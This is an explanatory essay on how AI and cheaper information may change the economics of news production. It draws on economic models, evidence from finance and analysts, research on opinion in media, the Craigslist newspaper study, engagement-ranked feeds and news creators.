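AI answers may leave less room for expansion than links do. Pearce reports a study by Aengus Bridgman and Taylor Owen of how four AI models handle Canadian news. When the models had web access and were asked about specific recent articles, their answers covered enough of the original reporting to substitute for it in 54 to 81% of cases, but named the outlet in the text in only 1 to 16%. These figures don't show how many visits publishers lost.

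### An early gain and a later loss

AI also makes existing facts easier to use, which Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet represent as a rise in γ. As facts spread faster, having one before others do becomes less valuable, but better tools also make the next fact cheaper to find. In their numerical example, when γ rises from 1 to 1.4, the long-run stock of facts falls from 6.18 to 5.21.

Readers can draw on γ times the stock. This amount jumps from 6.18 to 8.65 as soon as AI arrives, because γ rises before the stock shrinks. It then drifts down as producers cut back. A survey of public knowledge taken in the first years would therefore show an improvement whether or not the long-run effect was harmful.

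Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also draw a chart in which the decline continues until readers know less than they did before AI, though they note that readers could instead end up knowing more. Under the formulas behind their numerical example, usable knowledge settles at 7.29, which is 18% above where it began. As long as value and cost depend only on γ times the stock, better access always leaves readers knowing more in the long run. They end up knowing less only if there is also a much steeper fall in the reward for being first or a loss of visits.

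With both changes at work, the long-run result in this example depends on (1 − λ)γ, which is 0.8 before AI. If γ then rises to 1.4, readers end up better informed as long as λ stays below about 0.43, and collapse comes only above about 0.64. At a λ of 0.4, the stock of facts is 27% smaller than before AI, but readers can use about 3% more. The economist Wei Li asked for a threshold of this kind in a published reply, *Discussion of “The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem”* (2025), writing that without calibrated simulations, readers are left unsure how large the effects might be or which matter most.

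Other economists have modeled ways that knowledge could collapse without any loss of income for publishers. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people who add a little to shared knowledge as they learn about their own problems. If AI gives them good enough personal advice, they stop making the effort to learn, and the shared knowledge can eventually vanish. *Market Design for AI* (2026) describes a "curse of precision", in which writers rely on a good AI system, their work becomes more alike, and the next system trains on poorer material.

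*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) challenges Acemoglu and colleagues on several points, including that nobody has measured how readily people give up learning and that the AI in their model cannot produce general knowledge. It does accept a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, as partial evidence. The objection about what AI can produce also applies to Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, because the AI in their model never finds a fact, while the Reuters bot that reads regulatory filings has already found a few.

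### When untruth is cheaper to produce

The second half of the model lets producers publish untrue items. Truthful reporting costs more, but it attracts both kinds of reader, while an untrue item attracts only those who cannot tell. If the two kinds of reader value new information equally, the untrue share of new items is

*P* = 1 − [(ω/(1 − ω))·(θ/(1 − θ))]^(1/(1 − σ))

whenever this is above zero. Otherwise it is zero. Suppose half of readers can tell (ω = 0.5) and σ is 0.5. If an untrue item costs half as much as a true one, *P* is 0. At a θ of 0.4 it is about 0.56, and at 0.3 about 0.82.

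In the middle case, the share of new items that are true stays at 44%. At that share, readers who can tell which items are true concentrate their time on them, and each true item gets 1.5 minutes from these readers for every minute it gets from the others. A true item therefore earns 2.5 times as much as an untrue one, but it also costs 2.5 times as much to produce, so producers have no reason to switch. If θ falls, untrue items are more profitable until true ones become scarce enough to earn back their extra cost.

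Under the formula, untrue items disappear when ω + θ is at least 1. If 70% of readers can tell true items from untrue ones, untrue items are published only if they cost less than 30% as much to produce as true ones. Improving readers' judgement can therefore reduce untruth as much as changing producers' costs. At a θ of 0.3, raising ω from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the untrue share from 82% to 59%, and raising it to 0.7 cuts the share to zero.

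λ does not appear in the formula. Intermediaries take the same proportion of time from true and untrue items, so lost visits shrink both without changing the mix. Anyone who blames falling traffic for pushing publishers into falsehood needs a different argument from this one. The number of true items also falls as θ falls. With the chart's numbers and a given stock of facts, output of true items is 53% lower at a θ of 0.3 than at 0.5, although producers publish about two and a half times as many items in total.

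The amount of untruth also depends heavily on σ, which nobody has measured for news. At a θ of 0.4, *P* is about 0.40 if σ is 0.2 and 0.87 if σ is 0.8. In Ethosfera's 2026 interview *Joseph Stiglitz on AI and the economics of truth*, Stiglitz placed society in the mixed state, with plenty of good information and "a lot of garbage". Ventura-Bolet feared a drift toward a state with only lies. Both are judgements, since the model's mixed state covers any share of untruth from 1% to 99%.

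### It depends which step becomes cheap

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet (2026), in *AI and the Future of Humanity's Knowledge*, treat the fall in θ as the clearest effect of AI. They argue that AI cuts costs most for low-quality content. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *The Economics of Information Pollution in the Age of AI*, build the same idea into a separate model, where AI replaces labour in low-quality work but only assists it in high-quality work. Both models start from this assumption, so they are not independent evidence for it.

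An example with invented costs shows how much the result depends on the assumption. If a true story costs $600 to find and check and $400 to write, and an untrue one costs only the $400 to write, then θ is 0.4. With ω and σ at 0.5 as before, *P* is 0.56.

| What AI does | True story | Untrue story | θ | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000 | $400 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Halves the cost of writing | $800 | $200 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
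| Cuts finding and checking by a third | $800 | $400 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Does both | $600 | $200 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

The cost of writing has fallen faster than the cost of finding or checking facts, so the second row is closest to what has happened so far. But θ rises for stories built on public documents, which AI can search and check, and falls for stories that depend on a frightened source. If AI makes a true account of a court ruling almost as cheap as a false one, producers in the model have no reason to invent the ruling. False stories should increase most on subjects that need original reporting.

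Actual prices create a problem for the model. NewsEngine advertises articles for 0.3 cents in AI charges, and a machine could write false ones for the same. If a reported story costs $1,000, θ would be about 0.000003. Under the model, producers would then publish almost nothing true unless nearly every reader could spot false stories. Newspapers still report real events, so something the model leaves out must protect them.

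### Subscriptions, reputation and opinion

Penalties are one protection against untrue stories. If a libel claim or a loss of trust adds an expected $200 to the cost of each untrue story in the second row of the table, that cost rises to $400, θ returns to 0.5 and untruth disappears. Redazione Zero's ban on AI crime reporting is a response to this kind of penalty. Li counts both legal liability and damage to reputation as ways of making lies more expensive, and Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet also count legal liability.

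In the model, however, a publisher that prints a falsehood suffers no loss later. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet say in a footnote that adding reputation might be an important extension. They cite a field experiment in which concern about AI misinformation lowered trust in news generally but raised demand for the most trusted sources. The model's less discerning readers spread their time across every item on the internet, but a reader who goes straight to a familiar newspaper does not, so flooding the internet with cheaply made falsehoods would win much less of her attention.

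They also leave out subscriptions, saying only that there is broad agreement on the limits of that business. This matters because subscribers pay before they know what the news will be, as the customers of the old news agencies did, so their payments don't fall with each visit lost to a chatbot. A newspaper funded by subscriptions has a lower effective λ than one funded by advertising, at least until subscribers decide that the chatbot is enough. Li similarly distinguishes news, which depends on attention, from science, where grants and patents pay for discoveries.

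Rivals can copy an investigation even if the outlet that published it has a trusted name or charges for subscriptions. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026) cites research showing that other sites copy much online news almost immediately.

The model also fits opinion less well than its two categories might suggest. In the model, readers who can tell true from untrue spend no time on untrue items, but many careful readers enjoy opinion columns. If everyone spent as much time on a column as on a report, and the column cost less to produce, the formula would have producers publish only columns, even if they never lost a visit. That is hard to believe, since columnists need something to write about. Honest predictions fit no better, because a forecast of an appeal is neither true nor untrue when it is published. Conjecture fits best, because someone who publishes an unsupported claim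 that the judge came under pressure saves the cost of checking it, and careful readers ignore it. If conjecture becomes cheaper relative to reporting, producers should therefore publish more of it.

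## What happened in finance when facts became cheap?

Finance can supply the measurements that these models lack. Software began writing up company results eight years before ChatGPT, and by then the cost of data had been falling for decades. Companies also eventually publish their profits, so researchers can check whose forecasts were right.

### Automated earnings stories

Until 2014, reporters at the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, wrote about 300 stories a quarter on the profits of US public companies. Colford announced in *A leap forward in quarterly earnings stories* that software would take over most of this work. The software turns figures from Zacks Investment Research, a data company, into a story of 150 to 300 words within seconds. The AP expected to publish up to 4,400 stories a quarter. One of them reported that the snack maker Inventure Foods had lost $2.6 million when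 analysts had expected a profit.

Simmons (2017), writing for Stanford's business school, describes how the accounting researchers Elizabeth Blankespoor, Ed deHaan and Christina Zhu measured the effect of restating facts alone. The AP added companies in stages, so the researchers could compare those that already had automated stories with those that didn't yet. The stories contained no new facts and came out a few hours after each company's own press release, so any change in trading had to come from spreading what was already public.

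They looked at 2,433 smaller companies, with a median market value of $250 million, whose results the AP had never covered. Within a year, two-thirds of them were getting stories. Once a company had automated coverage, trading in its shares within two days of its results rose by 11% on average. Investors could also buy or sell more of these shares without moving the price. Nieman Lab's *The AP's automated coverage of the stock market increases trading* (2016) had reported a 38% rise in trading, apparently from an earlier version of the study.

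Prices did not reflect the news any faster, though. Foster School of Business' *I, Robot Journalist* explains that professional investors had the figures within seconds, so prices had already moved by the time the stories appeared. The researchers attribute the extra trading to ordinary investors. The stories brought known facts to more people, and probably took few readers from other outlets, which had mostly ignored these companies. A chatbot that summarises a newspaper's investigation could take readers from that newspaper.

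In Colford's announcement, the AP promised no job cuts and said it would use the time saved for work that software could not do: explaining what the numbers meant, covering companies' calls with investors, spotting trends and finding exclusive stories. Some months later, Philana Patterson, the AP editor in charge, said in White's *Automated earnings stories multiply* that automation had freed about 20% of the time staff had spent on earnings reports, and that the AP was putting more reporters on stories "that break news that no one else has". She also said that mistakes were rarer than when people wrote the reports.

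That is a move toward original reporting, as the rival hypothesis predicts. But the evidence is thin, because neither account gives the number of exclusives that followed, and the AP had invested in the company that supplied the software. The saving was also modest, at a fifth of the time spent on one kind of story. Explanation seems to have kept its value. Talking Biz News reported research by an accounting student named Guest, who found that journalists' own analysis of earnings improved investors' trading decisions. Guest thought this helped explain why outlets kept paying for analysis while cheap sources of information multiplied.

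### Quick signals and careful analysis

The AP's stories reached the market too late to matter to professionals, but cheap information that arrives early can change which research they buy. *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (Dugast and Foucault, 2017) models this with two products. The first is a quick signal, such as a recommendation from software that scans a company's filing for key phrases. It is right with probability θ and is otherwise noise. The second comes later, after people have studied the accounts, and shows whether the quick signal was genuine.

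Suppose a share will be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal odds, so it trades at $50. A quick signal then points to $100. There is an 80% chance that the signal is genuine and a 20% chance that it is noise, in which case the odds are still even. Careful analysis shows which it is. If nobody has traded on the signal yet, people who buy the analysis gain $50 a share when the signal is genuine and nothing when it is noise, an average of $40. If fast traders have already pushed the price up to $90, people who buy the analysis gain only $10 a share when the signal is genuine. When it is noise, they gain $40 by selling at $90 when the share is worth $50 on average. Their average gain falls to $16.

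| Reliability of the quick signal (θ) | Average gain from careful analysis if the price has not moved | Average gain if fast traders have moved it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $15 | $21 |
| 0.5 | $25 | $25 |
| 0.8 | $40 | $16 |

A quick signal takes most of the profit out of careful analysis if it is reliable, but increases that profit if it is unreliable, because it creates mistakes to correct. In the full model, cheaper quick signals raise demand for careful analysis only if their reliability, θ, is below a threshold that is less than one half. Above that threshold, some people stop buying the careful analysis. Producing it still costs the same, so the remaining buyers each pay more, like the remaining readers of a newspaper that has lost half its audience to a copier. Asset prices then reflect more information at first but less in the long run.

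Dugast and Foucault's result differs from that of the Grossman-Stiglitz model, where cheaper research always makes prices more informative, because they account for the time that good analysis takes. They cite a study by Weller, which found that prices contain less information about future earnings where algorithmic traders are more active. This association fits their model but could have other causes. *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (Dugast and Foucault, 2025) uses a different model and reaches a more reassuring result. A flood of new data can lead quantitative investors to search less hard for good predictors, but prices always become more informative because the best predictors improve.

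### Studying companies or studying other traders

When data become easier to process, traders may also change what they study. In the model in *Long Run Growth of Financial Data Technology* (Farboodi and Veldkamp, 2019), investors divide their data-processing capacity between "fundamental" data, which help them forecast a company's profits, and "demand" data, which help them recognise trades unrelated to those profits. An investor who knows that people are buying a share because of a fad can sell to them at a high price. She can also subtract the fad's effect from the share price to see more clearly what better-informed traders believe.

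Demand data are worth little when nobody knows much about companies, since there are no informed traders to learn from. They become more valuable as prices become more informative. The amount of fundamental data that an investor processes is

Ω_f = √(*K*χ/(χ + ξ⁴))

where *K* is total processing capacity, χ is the relative cost of demand data and ξ measures how strongly the price responds to news about profits compared with uninformed trades. Farboodi and Veldkamp estimate χ at about 21. For a given capacity, an investor then processes 98% as much fundamental data as one who ignored demand data altogether if ξ is 1, 75% as much if ξ is 2, and 45% as much if ξ is 3.

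They fitted the model to S&P 500 companies from 1985 to 2015, assuming that data processing grew by about 20% a year. In the simulation, investors at first do almost nothing but fundamental analysis, the study of companies. Then demand analysis grows so quickly that fundamental analysis falls, even though total capacity is still growing. In the long run, both grow at the same rate.

In the simulation, prices keep becoming more informative even as fewer investors research companies, because those who study demand infer what others know and trade on it. Critics of this kind of trading worry that prices will become less informative. The simulation is fitted to share prices and company accounts, so it doesn't measure how traders spent their time. Still, it gives a reason not to assume that less original research must leave a market worse informed.

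### Better short-term forecasts, worse long-term ones

The best evidence on how people redirect their effort comes from sell-side analysts, who work for brokerages and publish forecasts for investors. *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?* (Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard, 2021) studied how these forecasts changed as "alternative data" grew. Alternative data is information about a company that it did not disclose itself, such as card payments, satellite images of car parks and social media posts. It helps a lot in forecasting the next few months but little in forecasting the distant future. *Alternative Data and Forecasting Horizon* (Foucault) reviewed 26 academic papers that used such data to predict sales, earnings or share returns, and none found that the data worked beyond one year.

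Dessaint and colleagues start with an analyst who has to forecast both horizons and finds it tiring to do both. Her cost of effort is

*as*² + *bl*² + *csl*

where *s* is effort on the short term, *l* is effort on the long term and *c* is the strain of combining them. Suppose that effort pays equally at both horizons, that profits at the two horizons are unrelated and that *a*, *b* and *c* are all 1. She divides her effort equally. If cheap data reduce *a* to 0.75, her short-term effort rises by half and her long-term effort falls by a quarter. If profits at the two horizons are related, better short-term information also helps with the long term. With these costs it makes up for the lost effort only if at least 71 cents of each extra dollar of short-term profit carries through to the long term.

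Dessaint and colleagues measured the quality of real forecasts by R², the share of the variation in companies' actual profits that an analyst's forecasts explained. They calculated it for each analyst on each day, using 65.9 million observations from 14,379 analysts between 1983 and 2017. On average, R² was about 80% for forecasts less than a year ahead and 31% for those more than four years ahead.

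Over the last 25 years of that period, R² rose by 11.5 percentage points for forecasts up to a year ahead and fell by 20 points for forecasts more than four years ahead. Alternative data spread during the same years, but much else changed too, so the trend alone is not enough to conclude that alternative data caused it.

Their second test comes closer. StockTwits, a social network where investors post short messages about shares, grew at different speeds for different companies after 2009, exposing some analysts to far more of its data than others. Dessaint and colleagues measured exposure partly by the number of users who followed each company, which changes mainly when new people join, not when the company makes news. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure raised R² by 0.5 to 0.7 points for forecasts up to a year ahead, made no clear difference between one and two years, and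 lowered R² by 1.5 to 1.9 points beyond two years. The gap between short-term and long-term accuracy widened more for analysts who covered many companies, as the theory predicts if combining tasks is the problem.

The effect is small compared with the long-run trend. R² falls by 16.7 points for each extra year of horizon, and the increase in exposure raises that drop to 17.5 points. Over the decades, the drop grew from 6.6 to 17.2 points. StockTwits is only one of hundreds of sources of alternative data, so the total effect could be much larger, but this test can't measure it.

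### Analysts with generative AI

Research on generative AI suggests a similar limit on attention. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compares analysts' reports from before and after the financial data service FactSet added generative AI to its product in 2023. Reports associated with FactSet drew on 26% more sources, covered 24% more topics, used 21% more analytical methods and came out sooner. But analysts' forecasts became relatively less accurate when they had more information to process. A machine-learning program given the same inputs did not get worse, which suggests that the information was sound and the analysts struggled to absorb it.

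Other results are more favourable. *AI-powered Analysts* finds that analysts at brokerages that use more AI make more accurate earnings forecasts, partly because AI offsets fatigue and excessive optimism. *Has Earnings Forecast Accuracy Improved in the AI Era?* (2026) reports that forecasts for both large and small US companies improved substantially from 2023 onward. This is weaker evidence that AI helps, because forecasting was unusually hard during the pandemic and would probably have become easier anyway.

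The finding most relevant to newsrooms is that analysts at brokerages that invested in AI used the time they saved to take a greater part in companies' earnings calls and begin covering new companies and industries. They also made bolder and better forecasts, particularly where private information was important and obtainable. Results were consistent with this when Morgan Stanley launched AskResearchGPT, an in-house assistant. The equivalent in a newsroom would be a reporter who leaves press releases to software and goes out to find sources.

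Analysts have a strong reason to offer more than public facts, because a summary of them earns nothing when share prices already reflect them. Pan, Cui and Yang (2026), in *Can Generative AI Truly Democratize Investment Analysis?*, asked Google's Gemini Deep Research for outlooks on shares and then tracked how the shares performed. Its predictions of whether prices would rise or fall were no better than chance at any horizon, and portfolios built on them did worse than the index. The outlooks followed the mood and prominence of the online sources, neither of which predicted returns. Human analysts' judgements about the future, by contrast, did contain information that prices did not yet reflect. Lv (2025), in *Do Sell-side Analyst Reports Have Investment Value?*, used language models to analyse the text of analysts' reports and found that it predicted returns. The discussion of companies'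 strategic outlook contributed most.

### Which lessons apply to news?

Evidence from finance suggests that the effect of making facts easier to get depends on whether the technology does the routine work or makes people more productive at it. When the AP's software took over short earnings stories, reporters had time for other work. Alternative data made analysts' short-term work more rewarding, which drew their effort away from long-term work. Either could happen as newsrooms adopt AI. A system that publishes sports results unaided frees a reporter for other work, while one that lets her write five quick commentaries a day may keep her writing commentary.

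A cheap, early version of a story can also weaken demand for the thorough one, just as a quick signal can. The reassuring part of Dugast and Foucault's result is less likely to apply to news. In finance, when a quick signal is wrong, people with better analysis can profit by trading against it. A newspaper that disproves a rumour can't make that trade unless people can bet on the event, and many people who saw the rumour will never read the correction. The newspaper can earn money from accuracy only if subscribers value it over time.

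Publishers also have demand data, since they can see which stories people click on. Investors who study demand make money by trading against uninformed buyers, which pushes the price back toward what the company is worth, whereas a publisher that sees readers clicking on a rumour makes money by giving them more of it.

The biggest difference between finance and news is that people in finance are scored on their predictions. Analysts whose forecasts are accurate are more likely to win promotion, according to research that Dessaint and colleagues cite, and traders lose their own or their clients' money when they are wrong. With these incentives, easier access to data moved effort toward predictions that events would soon confirm or refute. Columnists are rarely scored this way. If a columnist writes that a company's appeal will fail and the company wins, no published record counts the error,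 and the columnist's pay does not depend on it.

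## Has the news market rewarded opinion and speculation before?

Long before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, cable television and the internet made it much cheaper to reach an audience but did little to make investigations cheaper. Like AI, they lowered the cost of commentary relative to reporting. Research on that period shows how publishers and audiences behaved the last time commentary became easier to publish, but it can't show what AI will do, because rivals could not yet rewrite a story for a fraction of a cent.

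### Old outlets changed a little, new ones differed a lot

*Facts Versus Opinions* (Kavanagh, Marcellino and colleagues, 2019), a study from the US research institute RAND, compared the wording of news across three decades. The researchers ran stories and transcripts through RAND-Lex, software that scores text on 121 linguistic measures by counting words and phrases. Some measures pick up official titles and references to time, and others pick up emotion or argument. For newspapers, they used the front pages from every eighth day between 1989 and 2017, including more than 27,000 articles from the national papers alone. They split the period at 2000, when cable audiences began to grow quickly and the share of Americans using the internet passed half.

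| Comparison | Outlets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newspapers before and after 2000 | New York Times, Washington Post, St. Louis Post-Dispatch | Small shift from events, dates and official titles toward storytelling, emotion and personal perspective |
| Broadcast television before and after 2000 | Main news programmes on ABC, CBS and NBC | Gradual but clearer shift toward interviews, unplanned speech, opinion and argument |
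| Cable against broadcast, 2000 to 2017 | Prime-time programmes on CNN, Fox News and MSNBC against the three broadcasters | Stark difference, with cable far more argumentative and relying more on opinion than on facts |
| Online against print, 2012 to 2017 | Six political news sites, including Breitbart and HuffPost, against the three newspapers | Marked difference, with the sites more conversational, personal and persuasive |

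Kavanagh and colleagues call the overall change subtle, and they stress that even the most different outlets still had a lot in common.

The choice of samples explains some of the contrast. Cable channels schedule their pundits in prime time, so a comparison with an evening news bulletin was bound to show a sharp difference, as the RAND team acknowledges. The newspaper sample contains only front-page stories, so a paper could have doubled its opinion section without changing the result. The software also measures style, which is only loosely connected to whether a claim can be checked. For example, a report that a mayor wept at a funeral uses emotional language, but readers can still check whether it happened.

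Even with those limits, the findings show how Americans could have ended up consuming more opinionated news without any newspaper choosing to change. Established newspapers barely changed, and most of the subjective material came from outlets that were new or had recently become popular. RAND did not test whether these outlets also changed the established ones.

### How established outlets responded to digital rivals

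*Opinion Trumps Facts*, by Chatterji, Hasan and colleagues, tested this on more than five million online articles about politics that US outlets published between 2014 and 2021. The paper counts 1,246 outlets, while *The opinion economy*, a Rotman Insights Hub article about the same project, puts the number at roughly 2,000.

The researchers asked people to read 1,000 randomly chosen articles and rate, from 1 to 5, how much the author was expressing a personal opinion. Each article got about ten ratings, which the researchers adjusted because some raters give higher scores than others. They then trained a neural network to predict the ratings from the text and applied it to the rest. Every article received a score on a continuous scale instead of being sorted into fact or opinion. Scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.94, with an average of 0.40. The score doesn't distinguish a considered judgement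 from a guess about what somebody secretly did, so it measures the opinion part of speculative content much better than the conjecture part.

Articles from outlets less than ten years old scored 0.026 higher on opinion than articles from older outlets about the same event, after adjusting for how much each outlet published. Chatterji and colleagues express this as 6.7% more opinionated. The difference is real but small, about a tenth of the standard deviation across all articles, so knowing an outlet's age helps very little in predicting how opinionated an article is. Young outlets also produced only 11% of the articles.

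For each article, the researchers counted how many articles other outlets had already published about the same event. The average was about 41, five of them from young outlets. Articles became more opinionated as that number rose, at both old and young outlets. This fits the differentiation argument, since a newspaper that publishes the same facts after many others needs something else to offer.

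But another possible explanation is that late articles about any event contain more commentary because readers already know what happened. To get around this, Chatterji and colleagues used the number of new events in the preceding period to isolate changes in competition, presumably because new events draw coverage away from older ones. They found that opinion rose faster with competition at established outlets than at young ones, and that competition from young outlets accounted for most of the effect on established ones. Their short paper quantifies the gap between established and young outlets but shows the response to competition only as curves on a chart, so it is hard to judge how much a typical newspaper changed.

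It is also unclear whether the change was profitable. Dror Shvadron, one of the researchers, told Rotman Insights Hub that more opinionated articles got more attention on social media but did not necessarily bring more visits to the publisher's site, where the ads are. Twitter posts responding to such articles expressed more anger, although Shvadron would not call this a causal effect. If opinion didn't bring in more visits, its main attraction was probably its low cost. Shvadron says a single six-month investigation can cost up to $300,000. A young company with little money could hardly afford that instead of a column, and an older one with falling revenue might also choose the column.

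Shvadron also sees established outlets going the other way, citing the New York Times, which kept doing large investigations and charged for access. An average across a thousand outlets may not show that a few did the opposite.

### What newspapers cut when the money went

The Craigslist study tests the effect of financial pressure alone and shows which coverage newspapers gave up and which they kept. In 2000, US newspapers earned $49 billion from advertising, 40% of it from classified ads. Djourelova and colleagues identified the newspapers with the most to lose as those that employed a classified advertising manager before Craigslist arrived. They followed more than 1,500 newspapers from 1995 to 2010, using industry yearbooks that list editors, executives and other staff by job title.

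In a 2021 version of the study, a typical paper lost about 1.2 of its 21 listed jobs, or 6%, after Craigslist arrived in its county. The whole effect came from papers that depended on classified advertising, which lost 14% of their jobs. Compared with other papers, they cut editors covering politics by about a quarter but did not significantly change the number of sports or entertainment editors. They also published about 30% fewer articles naming their state's candidates for Congress, including sitting members, while their coverage of the president and the party leaders in Congress held steady. Djourelova and colleagues suggest this is because news agencies supply stories about national politicians, but newsrooms have to write their own about local representatives.

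The papers cut coverage that was expensive and hard to replace, and kept cheaper material. They printed as many pages as before and did not close at a higher rate, but their circulation per head fell by about 4%. Surveys suggest that the readers who left were those interested in the news section. Djourelova and colleagues also find that where local political coverage shrank, people voted more along party lines and ideologically extreme candidates for Congress did better.

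This study doesn't measure opinion, so it doesn't show that newspapers replaced reporters with columnists. If anything, commodity information took up a larger share of the paper. That response made sense in 2005, when a subscriber in a small city might still have relied on the local paper for national news. It would make much less sense now that readers can get the same national news free from a chatbot.

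*News Consumption in the Digital Age* (Capozza, Haaland and colleagues, 2026), a review of the economic research, describes a study by Bhuller and colleagues of the arrival of broadband in Norway. Newspaper revenue fell dramatically, and local papers cut costs, as American papers did. Unlike the American papers, they also reduced their share of tabloid content and published more serious news that other sites were unlikely to duplicate.

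One possible reason for the difference is that Craigslist took money from American papers without bringing any competing news, so they had no new reason to be distinctive. Broadband took money too, but it also let readers get tabloid stories anywhere, while local reporting remained hard to find elsewhere. AI resembles broadband because it both costs publishers money and gives their readers many substitutes. The Norwegian case is therefore the better guide to how publishers might respond, although it is only one country, and its papers still had enough money to keep reporting.

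### What people click on and what they pay for

Publishers respond to pressure partly according to what audiences reward, and clicks and payments give very different answers about what that is.

Online publishers can show different headlines for the same story to different readers and count the clicks. Using randomised tests of this kind, Robertson and colleagues found in 2023 that each extra negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%. If 100,000 people see a headline and 2% of them click, one more negative word would add about 46 visits to the original 2,000. If advertisers pay $10 per 1,000 visits, those 46 are worth 46 cents. The gain is tiny, but it costs nothing, and a site can repeat it on every story. An article with a negative headline can still be accurate, so this is evidence about headlines and doesn't show that readers prefer guesswork to facts.

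Experiments that pay writers for attention come closer to testing what happens to the content, and Capozza and colleagues describe several of them:

- Berger gave German journalists a financial incentive to attract attention, and they wrote more negative and emotional headlines. Readers clicked on these more and learned less.
- Balbuzanov and colleagues worked with a Kenyan news outlet and compared payment per click with payment per article. Writers on pay-per-click produced less local news and more attention-grabbing political stories.
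- Serra-Garcia asked freelance professionals in the US to summarise scientific studies. Those with attention incentives wrote less informative summaries, and more people clicked on them.

These experiments are the most direct evidence that rewarding attention changes what people write, because the experimenters varied the incentive and kept the job the same. The writers moved from useful facts toward emotionally arousing ones but didn't invent claims, which is a milder change than the hypothesis describes.

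Bursztyn and colleagues found that television viewers across the political spectrum chose opinion programmes over straight news, even when they stood to gain from learning objective facts. This helps explain why prime-time cable carries so much opinion. Noy and Rao found that American cable news devotes about half of its coverage of political issues to cultural topics, which attract more viewers who would otherwise watch entertainment than economic topics do.

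But people choose differently when they have time to think or have to pay. Chopra and colleagues built a news app that let users rewrite any story, such as by making it more entertaining or changing its political perspective. By far the most popular option was "Facts Only", which strips out opinion, and almost nobody asked for more negative news. Martin, Vasserman and Pfiffer examined which stories persuaded readers to subscribe when they hit a paywall. Readers were very willing to pay for local politics, public health and other hard news, and click data severely underestimated the demand for investigative journalism.

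Publishers that depend on advertising therefore get different signals from their audiences than publishers that depend on subscriptions. According to Capozza and colleagues, US newspapers earned about $49 billion from advertising and $11 billion from readers in 2005. By 2022, advertising revenue had fallen below $10 billion, while readers still paid close to $11 billion. Newspapers now have more reason to care about what people will pay for, although Capozza and colleagues warn that newspapers still have to find new subscribers on platforms that reward clicks.

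### Feeds that rank by engagement

On social media, software decides which posts each person sees, usually by predicting what will hold their attention. In an experiment with 8 million people in India, Kalra (2025) replaced this ranking with randomly chosen content for some users, whose use of the platform fell by 35%. Ranking by engagement does hold attention, and a platform that abandoned it would lose much of its business.

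It is less clear whether algorithmic ranking also favours worse content. In Kalra's experiment, people given a random feed saw 27% less toxic material, but mainly because those most interested in it spent less time on the platform. Their use fell by more than their exposure to toxic material, so they probably saw no less of it per minute. A more recent experiment by Gauthier and colleagues paid Americans on X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The algorithm demoted posts from mainstream media and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they switched it off. Reporters therefore lost audience to commentators.

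The ranking worked differently in an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. People who switched to a chronological feed spent less time there but saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources, some of which Meta's algorithm had apparently been filtering out. These systems reflect their owners' choices as well as users' appetites, so a market that rewards attention does not always reward speculation. Epstein and colleagues still give a reason for concern. In the feeds of 715 American users of X, the ranking tended to amplify values opposite to those the users said they held, while posts from accounts they followed matched their stated values.

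### News from personalities

News creators, individuals or small groups who publish about current affairs mainly on social and video platforms, have gained most visibly from these feeds. Reuters Institute's *How news creators are impacting politics and media around the world* (2026) reports that 27% of people surveyed across 48 countries and territories get information from them each week. Egan's *Are news creators really the new barbarians at the gate?* puts the figure at 46% if it includes entertainers who sometimes talk about the news.

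In the United States, 21% of adults and 38% of those under 30 regularly get news from news influencers, according to Pew Research Center's *News Influencers Fact Sheet* (2025). The overall share was the same a year earlier, so the American audience may have stopped growing.

Creators mostly comment on or explain news and seldom break stories. In politically polarised countries such as the US and Brazil, the creators people name most often tend to be partisan commentators. Allegations can also draw large audiences. Reuters Institute gives the example of a YouTuber's December 2025 video alleging fraud at Somali-run childcare centres in Minnesota. The video passed 100 million views and led to federal investigations, despite limited evidence.

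However, few people rely on commentary alone. Only 13% of the people Egan's team surveyed said that creators meet most or all of their news needs, including 3% who said all. Among people who get news from creators, 60% also read news online outside social media, compared with 51% of everyone surveyed. Egan takes this to mean that people use creators in addition to established outlets. It could equally mean that people who care about news use more sources of every kind, in which case the figures don't show whether a creator's audience would otherwise have read a newspaper.

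Audiences also seem to come more for explanation and speed than for agreement. Among Americans who regularly get news from influencers, 54% told Pew that a major reason was help in understanding events, and 54% cited quick reporting of breaking news, compared with 39% who cited shared opinions or values. The most successful creator in France, Hugo Travers (HugoDécrypte), uses a neutral, explanatory tone and reaches 28% of people under 35.

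Like Tucker Carlson, the former Fox News host and one of the best-known creators in the US, Travers has an audience that knows him by name. Such audiences can be valuable. CBS bought The Free Press, which the journalist Bari Weiss founded, for an estimated $150 million in 2025. But Egan expects many creators to enter and leave the business, because they struggle to keep producing enough material and to earn a living from it. Creators as a group can have a large weekly audience even if most of them earn very little.

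### What a cheap column earns

An invented example shows why cheap speculation might spread without making anyone rich. Suppose advertisers pay $10 for every 1,000 visits. A column guessing who pressured the judge in a court case costs $200 to write and draws 40,000 visits, so it brings in $400, for a profit of $200. Then AI cuts the cost of writing it to $10.

| | Before AI | With AI, before new rivals | With AI, after new rivals |
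|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a column | $200 | $10 | $10 |
| Visits | 40,000 | 40,000 | 1,000 |
| Advertising revenue | $400 | $400 | $10 |
| Profit | $200 | $390 | $0 |

The middle stage can't last. A profit of $390 on a column that costs $10 attracts new publishers, who need only a chatbot and a website. They keep entering until a typical column draws 1,000 visits, at which point it earns no more than it costs.

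The same reasoning applies to the first stage, where rivals should have kept entering the market until a column drew only 20,000 visits. The column made a profit, so something must have kept them out. Perhaps few people could write a readable guess by the evening, or perhaps the site had regular readers. AI removes the first barrier but not the second.

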